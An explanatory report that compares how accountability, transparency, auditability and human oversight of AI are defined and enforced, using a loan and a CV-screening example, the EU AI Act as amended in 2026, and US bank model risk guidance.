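# Accountability, transparency, auditability and human oversight as controls on AI in different sectors

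## What the four principles mean and how to compare them

Accountability, transparency, auditability and human oversight are four principles that governments, regulators and companies apply to artificial intelligence (AI). They are meant to keep people in charge of systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit payment, or that act on their own, as driverless cars do. Some of the rules that contain these principles, such as the European Union's AI Act, apply across sectors. Others cover a single sector, such as banking or aviation.

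Sectors use much the same terms for these principles, but the duties they refer to may differ. A bank and a hospital can both promise human oversight and then set up very different arrangements. Anyone drafting a rule for all sectors needs to know which principles mean the same thing in every sector and which vary.

A loan application helps to distinguish the terms. A bank runs a person's application through software it bought from another company, which predicts how likely the applicant is to repay. The score falls below the bank's cut-off, and a loan officer sends a refusal. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The applicant is affected by the decision but had no part in choosing the software.

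### Accountability

Accountability is a relationship in which an identifiable person or body (the actor) must explain its conduct to another (the forum) that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a board or the affected person. This definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens thought careless use had turned the word into "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and wanted a definition narrow enough to check against facts. He sets seven conditions: there is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the actor has an obligation, the obligation is to explain and justify, the subject is the actor's own conduct, the forum can ask questions, it can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

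If the bank published a page on its website about how it scores loans, that would not count as accountability under Bovens's conditions, because the page is addressed to nobody in particular, readers cannot question the bank about it, and the bank faces no consequences if the page is poor. All seven conditions would be met if the banking regulator asked why the bank refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants from other districts, found the answer weak and ordered the bank to change its cut-off.

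Scholars disagree about the last condition, that the actor may face consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks the possibility of a penalty separates being held to account from volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still win redress for people. Consequences can also include a ruined reputation.

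Accountability differs from responsibility and liability. Responsibility means having a duty or having caused something. The loan officer is responsible for reading the file even if nobody ever asks about it. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone or pay a penalty, and it can arise separately from accountability. A bank may settle a lawsuit on confidential terms without explaining its decision, or convince its regulator that the refusal was sound and owe no money. These distinctions are easier to make in English than in many other languages. Bovens lists French, German and Japanese among those with no exact equivalent of "accountability", although Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, says that Dutch has a similar pair in *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*.

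Finding the right actor is often harder than defining the relation. In the loan case, the software company's engineers chose the training data, the bank's risk department set the cut-off, and the officer pressed send. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it. The forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own actions. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation, which saves them from working out who did what, while a medical disciplinary tribunal examines the individual doctor. So hospitals and banks already differ in who usually has to answer for a decision, even before they use AI.

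An actor may also face several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The bank's board, for example, may accept a scoring model that a court finds unlawful. Bovens wrote about officials and public agencies, but the seven conditions fit a company equally well because none requires the actor to be a public body.

### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means giving a specified audience information about an AI system or about a decision made with it. A bank is transparent about its credit-scoring system if it publishes the kinds of data the system uses and how often its predictions turn out wrong. Transparency about a single decision is called an explanation, such as telling an applicant that their existing debts were too high for their income.

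Information about a model's overall performance cannot replace an explanation of an individual decision, or vice versa. An applicant who knows the model's overall error rate still cannot tell whether their own refusal was an error, and a regulator with a single refusal letter cannot tell whether the model disadvantages a whole group. The audience matters as much as the content. The scoring software's source code would be useful to a specialist examiner but not to most applicants, while a plain letter of reasons would be useful to most applicants but not to the examiner.

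Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, though people often use the two words as synonyms. A forum needs information before it can judge, but information alone does not create a forum.

### Auditability and audits

An audit is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria. A system is auditable if the records, access and criteria exist for someone other than the operator to check claims about it, whether or not anyone ever does. The bank's scoring is auditable if the bank has kept the application, the version of the model that scored it, the cut-off in force that day and the officer's notes, and if an examiner can get them two years later. If a bank overwrites its model every month and keeps no copies, an examiner cannot make that check, however frank the staff are.

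In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, though both qualities make an audit easier. For example, an examiner can run ten thousand test applications through a bank's model and count the refusals, even if nobody understands how the model works. The bank can also show the examiner its records in confidence without publishing them. Auditability is therefore useful where trade secrets, privacy or technical complexity limit openness.

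Even with good records, auditors who use different criteria can disagree about whether a system passes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the company Northpointe of racial bias in software that American courts used for bail and sentencing decisions. Probasco and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, report that some analysts trace the dispute to two ideas of fairness. One requires software to predict outcomes equally well for every race, and the other requires it to spread its mistakes equally across races. Software generally cannot do both.

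Who carries out an audit also matters. Verma and colleagues distinguish internal audits, which an organisation's own staff carry out, from external audits by outside firms, researchers, public bodies or civil society groups. Internal auditors can catch faults while developers can still fix them cheaply, but their findings are seldom shared outside the organisation, and outsiders do not regard them as independent. An external audit is more credible, but if it happens only after the system is in use, the bank may have refused many people by the time anyone finds the fault.

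### Human oversight

Human oversight means that people can understand, check, override or stop an AI system. It takes two main forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer must sign each refusal before the bank sends it. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the running system and can intervene, but doesn't approve each output. The bank's software would send refusals by itself while a manager monitored the daily figures and could switch it off if they looked odd.

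A human in the loop is sometimes a stricter control than a human on the loop, but automation bias can weaken it. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, and researchers have studied it closely among doctors. An officer who signs two hundred refusals a day without opening a file gives applicants very little protection. A manager on the loop who has good statistics and the authority to halt the system could well protect them better, at least against faults that show up across many cases, but would probably miss the single odd case that a careful officer would catch.

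Oversight differs from accountability mainly in timing. Bovens describes accountability as an actor explaining their conduct after the fact. He treats it as one form of control among several, alongside orders, incentives and rules that steer conduct in advance. The officer who spots an error and tears up the refusal letter before it is sent has exercised control without anyone having to account for the decision. Once the letter has gone out, the applicant needs someone with the power to reopen the case. Expecting to have to explain a decision can also make the officer read more carefully beforehand, and Bovens notes the same anticipation among public officials.

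### How the principles became standard

Most of the documents that made these words standard date from the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while African and South American countries appeared only through international bodies.

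Transparency was the most common principle in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, appearing in 73 of the 84 AI guidelines. Responsibility, which the survey grouped with accountability and liability, appeared in 60. No principle appeared in all 84. Jobin and colleagues report that the guidelines rarely define responsibility or accountability, and that they variously hold developers, designers, institutions or industry as a whole accountable. The guidelines also disagree on whether an AI system could itself be held accountable in the way a person is.

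Neither auditability nor human oversight was among the survey's eleven principles. The guidelines treated both as means to other ends, and proposed audits to achieve transparency or fairness or to prevent harm. Under transparency, mainly data protection offices and non-profit organisations proposed audits, while companies more often suggested technical solutions. One would expect this split if the organisations most likely to be audited were the least keen to propose audits, but the survey did not investigate motives.

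A second well-known review, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2020, sorted the contents of 36 documents into eight themes. It made human control of technology a separate theme and put auditing requirements under accountability. A larger review, of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020), again found no principle common to all and sharp disagreement about what people should do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 documents. Transparency appeared in 82.5% of them and accountability in 67%, according to Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI*.

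The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. It contains five principles, and leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a version of them a month later. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles by the time of the 2024 revision. The Recommendation expresses a political commitment and is not legally binding.

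Transparency and explainability share one of the five OECD principles, which covers general information about a system and, "where feasible and useful", the factors behind a particular output. People harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it. Accountability is a separate principle, but human oversight and auditability are not. Human oversight appears as a safeguard under the principle on human rights and democratic values, and the power to override or shut down a system comes under safety. The closest concept to auditability is traceability, which means keeping a record of datasets, processes and decisions. The 2024 revision moved traceability into the accountability principle. As Verma and colleagues point out, the European Commission's expert group on AI also placed auditability under accountability in its 2019 guidelines, but listed human agency and oversight as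 a separate requirement.

Bovens's seven conditions show how much the OECD text leaves open. Under the Recommendation, those who develop, deploy or operate AI should be accountable for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles, depending on their roles and the context. This identifies the actors and what they must account for, but the principle specifies no forum and no consequence. The phrase "responses to inquiry" comes closest to either. In the loan case, the Recommendation would make both the bank and the software company accountable, but a reader would have to look to national law to find out to whom. The lack of detail probably made it easier for so many governments to sign.

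### What governments mean by the same words

National guidance fills some of the gaps, but it differs from country to country. Probasco and Curlee, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared how Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States use six common terms.

All five governments want people to answer for harm that an AI system causes, but they differ over which people. Probasco and Curlee read the Australian and Canadian texts as placing accountability on an operator who can stop a system that is doing harm, whereas Japan's guidance gives responsibility to whoever can mitigate the damage, which they might do well before or after the event. Only Canada and the United Kingdom specify who answers when a government agency uses AI. In Canada, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or a named delegate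 is accountable, while the British guidance points to data protection officers. Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom give the affected person a part in the process, and only Australia mentions possible compensation.

The audience for explanations varies even more. Japan's guidance leaves this to be decided case by case. Australia's list includes users, creators, legal representatives and the public. The British guidance adds auditors and staff who rely on an AI system in their own decisions, and it expects people to be able to discuss a decision with "a competent human being". The American text extends explanations to "others, as appropriate". The countries also differ on what the audience should learn. Canada and the United Kingdom want people to know that an AI system is involved, how it works and why it produced its result, while Australia and Japan mention only the result. Canada also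 scales the duty to a decision's effects, requiring less explanation when they are brief and reversible than when they are permanent.

Probasco and Curlee acknowledge that the comparison has limits. It sets voluntary frameworks beside binding directives, and the British material is far more detailed than the rest, so some of the apparent differences may reflect the type of document more than policy. They see no substantial disagreement among the five governments on the principles themselves, but they worry that small differences will become entrenched once officials build regulations on them. The practical difference is already considerable for a bank that lends in all five countries, which might have to offer an applicant a conversation in one country but have no very definite obligation in another.

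### Five questions for comparing sectors

Industries can be compared in the same way. A principle keeps its meaning across sectors if the answers to five questions stay the same: who must act, for whom, about what, when, and with what consequence. The first three come from Bovens, who asks who owes an account, to whom, and about what. Timing and consequence replace his fourth question, why the actor feels obliged, because a check before a decision protects people differently from a review a year later, and a duty that nobody enforces may have no effect in practice.

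The differences between governments can be grouped by these questions. For "who must act", Canada's answer is an assistant deputy minister. Japan and Australia differ on "for whom", and Australian compensation comes under "with what consequence".

The table below shows how the questions might be answered for the refused loan. The answers assume an invented bank and plausible rules, not the law of any country. The last column shows what happens if the duty is not met.

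| Principle | Who must act | For whom | About what | When | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The bank | The regulator | Its use of the score and its reasons for the refusal | After the refusal, on request | A fine or an order to change the cut-off |
| Transparency, as explanation | The bank | The applicant | The main reasons for this refusal | With the refusal letter | The applicant can have the refusal set aside |
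| Auditability | The bank and the software company | An outside examiner | Records, model versions and access for testing | From before first use until the records expire | The bank must stop using the score |
| Human oversight | The loan officer | The applicant | The score and the rest of the file | Before the letter goes out | The bank must reopen the case |

Whether the answer to who must act differs between sectors depends on how generally it is stated. "The organisation concerned" fits every industry, so it would hide any differences, while "a bank" fits only banking, so every sector would look different. Naming the role gives a more useful comparison. If the duty falls on the deployer in both a bank and a hospital, the answer is the same, however different the two organisations are. If the duty moves from the deployer to the provider, or from an organisation to a licensed professional,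 the answer has changed.

Suppose a hospital buys similar software to rank patients for a treatment, and the rules require the software company to explain each ranking to the doctor. Two of the five answers change, because the explanation now comes from the provider instead of the deployer and goes to a professional user instead of the person who bears the result. A lawmaker who copied the bank's transparency rule into the hospital would give the patient a letter but leave the doctor without the information needed to question the ranking. The auditability row might need almost no change beyond replacing the bank examiner with an examiner of medical software.

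## The EU AI Act: one set of duties for many sectors

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest attempt so far to apply the four principles to many sectors through a single law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets the same core duties for software that scores loan applicants, grades students, screens CVs or forms part of a medical device. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed those duties and changed how the Act applies to some sectors. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a working copy of the whole amended Act with the changes marked.

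The core duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone software and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, people can judge the duties only by their wording.

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill jobs in its stores. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

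### How a system becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's duties on the four principles apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify. The first covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

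The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, gives recruitment as one example, so the CV tool falls under this route.

A provider can still argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) allows this argument for systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory tasks. A program that only converted CVs into a common layout might qualify, but the ranking tool would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling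 as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, according to the law firm Cooley, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form. Without it, outsiders would have had no easy way to see which companies had exempted themselves.

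The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, but a draft came out only in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). Osborne Clarke thinks the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026).

### What the provider must build in

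Before selling the tool, the software company must set up a risk management process, examine its training data for bias and write technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. Articles 12, 13 and 14 cover logging, information for deployers and human oversight.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it. For remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database, the Act lists the minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for CV screening, so the software company has some freedom to decide whether its logs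 show the model version, each applicant's score and any change a recruiter made.

Both companies must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for an applicant who begins to suspect discrimination after eight. A suitable period for recruitment logs might be longer, but under the Act the supermarket has to work that out itself.

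Article 13, on transparency, requires the software company to give instructions to the deployer, but not to job applicants. The instructions must state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy and the foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Some of the most useful information is required only conditionally. The company must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and must describe the tool's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

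*Article 14*, in the Commission's online copy on the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The extent of each depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. A recruiter who approves every rejection would fit the wording, and a manager who watches the overall figures and can intervene in individual cases probably would too.

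Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. This requirement is modest, and a company might try to meet it with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often recruiters catch a bad ranking, although researchers have run trials of that kind with doctors.

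The article is far more specific about remote biometric identification, where it does require humans in the loop. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

### What the deployer owes, and to whom

The supermarket's duties come mainly from AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The supermarket must follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A junior recruiter who has to accept the tool's ranking would not meet that standard. The Omnibus softened companies' separate duty under Article 4 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but it did not change the training requirement for overseers.

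The supermarket must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think normal use presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the national authority and suspend use. It must report serious incidents too, which under the Act include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully discriminated against women could count. The supermarket must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If it uses the tool on existing staff, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

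Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. They then send the results to the national authority. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

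The supermarket does not have to do any of this. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* links private providers of public services to tasks in the public interest, such as education, healthcare and housing. A city council that bought the same CV tool would have to carry out the assessment, although rejected applicants have much the same interests in either case. Member states may be able to close this gap because, according to the journal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Article 27 is a minimum that they can exceed, whereas the duties on providers are fully harmonised.

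The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (except those for critical infrastructure), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The supermarket must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require the supermarket to reconsider the application.

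The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, not just describe the procedure. A contribution published by AlgoSoc questions the right's practical effect, because data protection law already contains an equivalent right for automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It may therefore matter most where a recruiter uses the tool but makes the final decision, since the data protection rules focus on decisions made by machines alone.

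Article 50 sets transparency duties, separate from the high-risk rules, for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. One of them lets human oversight replace transparency. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written report without a label if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. Readers aren't told how the text was produced, but they know whom to hold accountable. Article 50 sets no standard for how careful the review must be, so a hurried editor might treat it as a formality.

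### Who checks

The Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. Sometimes the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to test products or inspect their makers. For most uses in Annex III, the provider's own assessment is enough.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider alone |
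| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied official technical standards or specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if such standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
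| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other products still under the Act's full rules | Whoever the product's own law requires |

The software company can therefore test its own tool, sign a declaration that it complies, attach the CE mark and start selling. The Act makes the CV tool auditable but does not require an outside audit before anyone uses it. The national market surveillance authority can later demand the technical documentation and any logs the company controls. If the tool does not comply, the company must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Member states also set penalties, including fines.

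If the company built the tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the company instead, while the national authority would still supervise the supermarket. Separate rules and a voluntary code cover the general-purpose models themselves.

Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and it avoids a queue for notified bodies, which may lack the staff to examine every recruitment or education system. But the supermarket could reject thousands of applicants before anyone independent examines the tool. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

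### Where sectors depart from the common text

The AI Act eases some duties for banks and insurers because financial law already regulates their internal governance. A bank that develops its own high-risk system can meet most of the quality management duty by following those governance rules, though risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting stay under the Act. A bank that uses someone else's system can meet its monitoring duty the same way. Either can keep the system's logs among the records that financial law requires. The Omnibus left these provisions in place.

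The relief is mostly procedural. A bank still needs competent people to oversee a credit model and must still explain a refusal covered by Article 86. A bank that scores consumers for credit must also carry out the fundamental rights assessment that the supermarket does not have to do.

Much less of the Act applies to aviation and vehicles. Section B of Annex I lists laws on aviation security, drones, cars, farm vehicles, trains and marine equipment. For high-risk systems under these laws, the amended Article 2(2) applies little of the Act beyond the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some closing provisions. Several of those closing provisions require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for each sector. The European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to incorporate equivalents of Articles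 8 to 15 "in due course". Those equivalents would cover logging, information for deployers and human oversight, but not the deployer duties in Article 26 or the fundamental rights assessment.

The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group. AI safety components in machines had been subject to both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Cooley explains that the Omnibus ended this overlap by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that toys, lifts and medical devices stay under the Act. Mature sector regulation cannot fully explain which products were moved, since medical devices also have a demanding approval system.

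Even for the products that stay, the common duties may be reduced. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. It could, for example, decide that medical device law already covers part of a manufacturer's record-keeping. The Commission can limit the technical requirements and the duties of providers and others in the supply chain, but not those in Article 26, so a hospital's duties as a deployer would remain.

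Police and migration authorities have both looser and stricter rules. EU or national law can exempt them from the two-person check on biometric matches as disproportionate. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the check, because a second opinion would be especially valuable where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Police also do not have to share sensitive operational data when they report problems.

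Police who want to use an AI system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours, but they don't need it when first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

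Employment rules may also vary by country. Member states can adopt or keep laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, so the supermarket could face extra duties in some countries but not others.

### The new dates and the missing standards

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The Omnibus postponed the former by 16 months and the latter by 12. The European Parliament and Council say compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were not in place on time. Cooley reports that industry and member states had raised concerns about the pace.

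Standards matter because the Act's requirements, worded to apply across sectors, are so general. A system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee it "effectively". European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into specifications that a company can test against, which leaves them some of the hard choices that the legislature did not make. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the points the standard covers. An audit needs records, access and criteria. The Act provides for the first two, but without standards the criteria stay vague, and a provider that assesses itself largely chooses its own.

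The Commission can write common specifications if suitable standards are not delivered. The Omnibus also requires it to request standards that cover both the AI Act and product law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this should spare companies from following two separate sets of standards.

The delay also increases the number of systems that can avoid the duties, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If the software company launched its CV tool in November 2027 and never changed its design significantly, the supermarket could keep using it without these duties. Many companies, however, update their software often enough to lose this exemption eventually. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether they change or not (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU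 AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

It is unclear whether an applicant can rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027, and a court would have to decide. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

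### The duty and the evidence

A persistent complaint about the Act is that the party with the legal duty often lacks the technical evidence to fulfil it. The supermarket must monitor the CV tool and explain rejections, but the software company has the test results and training data, as well as the logs if it runs the tool on its own servers.

Some of the missing evidence has to come from the deployer. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser describes deployers who regard compliance as "the vendor's job". The adviser repeatedly finds the same gaps in their readiness for Articles 26 and 27, and thinks the real test is whether an organisation can show how it uses, monitors and logs each system and how it escalates problems. For example, only the supermarket knows whether its recruiters ever overrule the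 ranking, so the software company cannot supply that evidence.

Article 13 is the supermarket's main source of technical evidence. It requires instructions that give the supermarket enough information to interpret the tool's output, and a deployer that must carry out a fundamental rights assessment can draw on them. But the full technical documentation goes to authorities and notified bodies, not to deployers. A market surveillance authority can also demand the company's logs, whereas Articles 13, 25 and 26 give the supermarket no equivalent right. The supermarket's own duty to keep logs covers only those it controls. It would have to negotiate for the rest in its contract, which would probably be possible for a large chain but not for a small shop.

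The Act gives more help to providers that depend on other companies. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. If a company turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over enough documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

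The supermarket could lose that help if it stopped paying for the CV tool and set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead. Changing the chatbot's purpose would make the supermarket the provider of a high-risk system, with the most demanding duties in the Act. To meet them, it would need test results and documentation it has never seen, but it would have no right to the chatbot company's cooperation if that company had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Chatbot companies have a strong reason to specify this. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Paul Weiss reads them, providers of multi-purpose systems should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts if they want to avoid the high-risk duties themselves.

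## Bank models and credit decisions

American supervisors issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000, long before legislators began drafting AI laws. The supervisors wanted to protect banks from their own mistakes. Separate laws protect applicants whom banks turn down, and these applicants learn quite different things about a model than supervisors do.

Suppose the bank in the loan case is American and has $80 billion in assets. The model it bought estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 8%.

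### How a bank checks a credit model

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise American banks. On 17 April 2026 they jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), which defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from the use of models. These consequences can arise when a model is wrong or when a bank misuses a sound one, such as by applying a score built for car loans to mortgages.

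The bank starts by entering the credit model in its inventory, a register of the models it uses or is developing. The entry might record the model's purpose, supplier, version and known weaknesses. The inventory also lets the bank see risks that several models share. If its mortgage and credit card models both use data from the same credit bureau, one fault in that data could distort both. The bank then judges how much depends on each model. A model that decides most of its consumer lending needs rigorous checks, while the bank might only monitor a minor one.

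Banks normally validate a model before first using it, and they begin with its conceptual soundness, which is whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. A validator might ask why the developers trained a credit model only on years of low unemployment. Theory is little help with some machine-learning models, and the agencies accept that measuring how much each input matters or comparing the results with another model's may be more practical. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

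Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave 10,000 accepted borrowers an average default risk of 3%, so the bank expected about 300 defaults and set its tolerance at 360. If 450 borrowers default, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

This test shows whether the people a bank accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. The bank will see losses if its model approves too many bad loans, but the model can reject reliable borrowers for years without producing a visible error. To check for such errors, a bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants who fall below the cut-off, or find out whether refused applicants repaid other lenders. SR 26-2 mentions neither method.

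Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. If the bank starts advertising to students, its applicants will no longer resemble the people in the training data, and a model that passed validation may become unreliable.

These checks depend on what the agencies call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Those experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and standing in the organisation. Challenge is not effective if, for example, an analyst finds that the model underestimates defaults among self-employed people and the head of lending can ignore the finding. The AI Act similarly expects the people who oversee a high-risk system to have competence and authority, but they oversee it while it is in use. Effective challenge starts during development, and a validator may never see an individual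 application.

Even if the bank's supplier refuses to disclose its code, data or method, the agencies expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance, to have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and to keep comparing its results with real outcomes. The supermarket with the CV tool has much the same problem, though an $80 billion bank probably has more bargaining power with its supplier.

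### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve had developed SR 11-7 with the OCC, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The validation steps are much the same in both documents, but SR 26-2 is looser in most other respects.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, allowing for size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant model risk |
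| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, excluding simple arithmetic and most fixed-rule software |
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, independence and standing |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | No set structure, since the rigour of the review matters more |
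| Periodic review | At least once a year | As often as the model warrants |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one, including recently retired models | Common industry practice |
| Board of directors | Should keep model risk within its tolerance | Not mentioned |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

There are reasonable arguments for some of this. An annual review may be too frequent for a minor model that never changes and too rare for one that changes every month. The agencies cite supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. But a bank under pressure to cut costs will find it easier to let the team that built a model do most of its validation.

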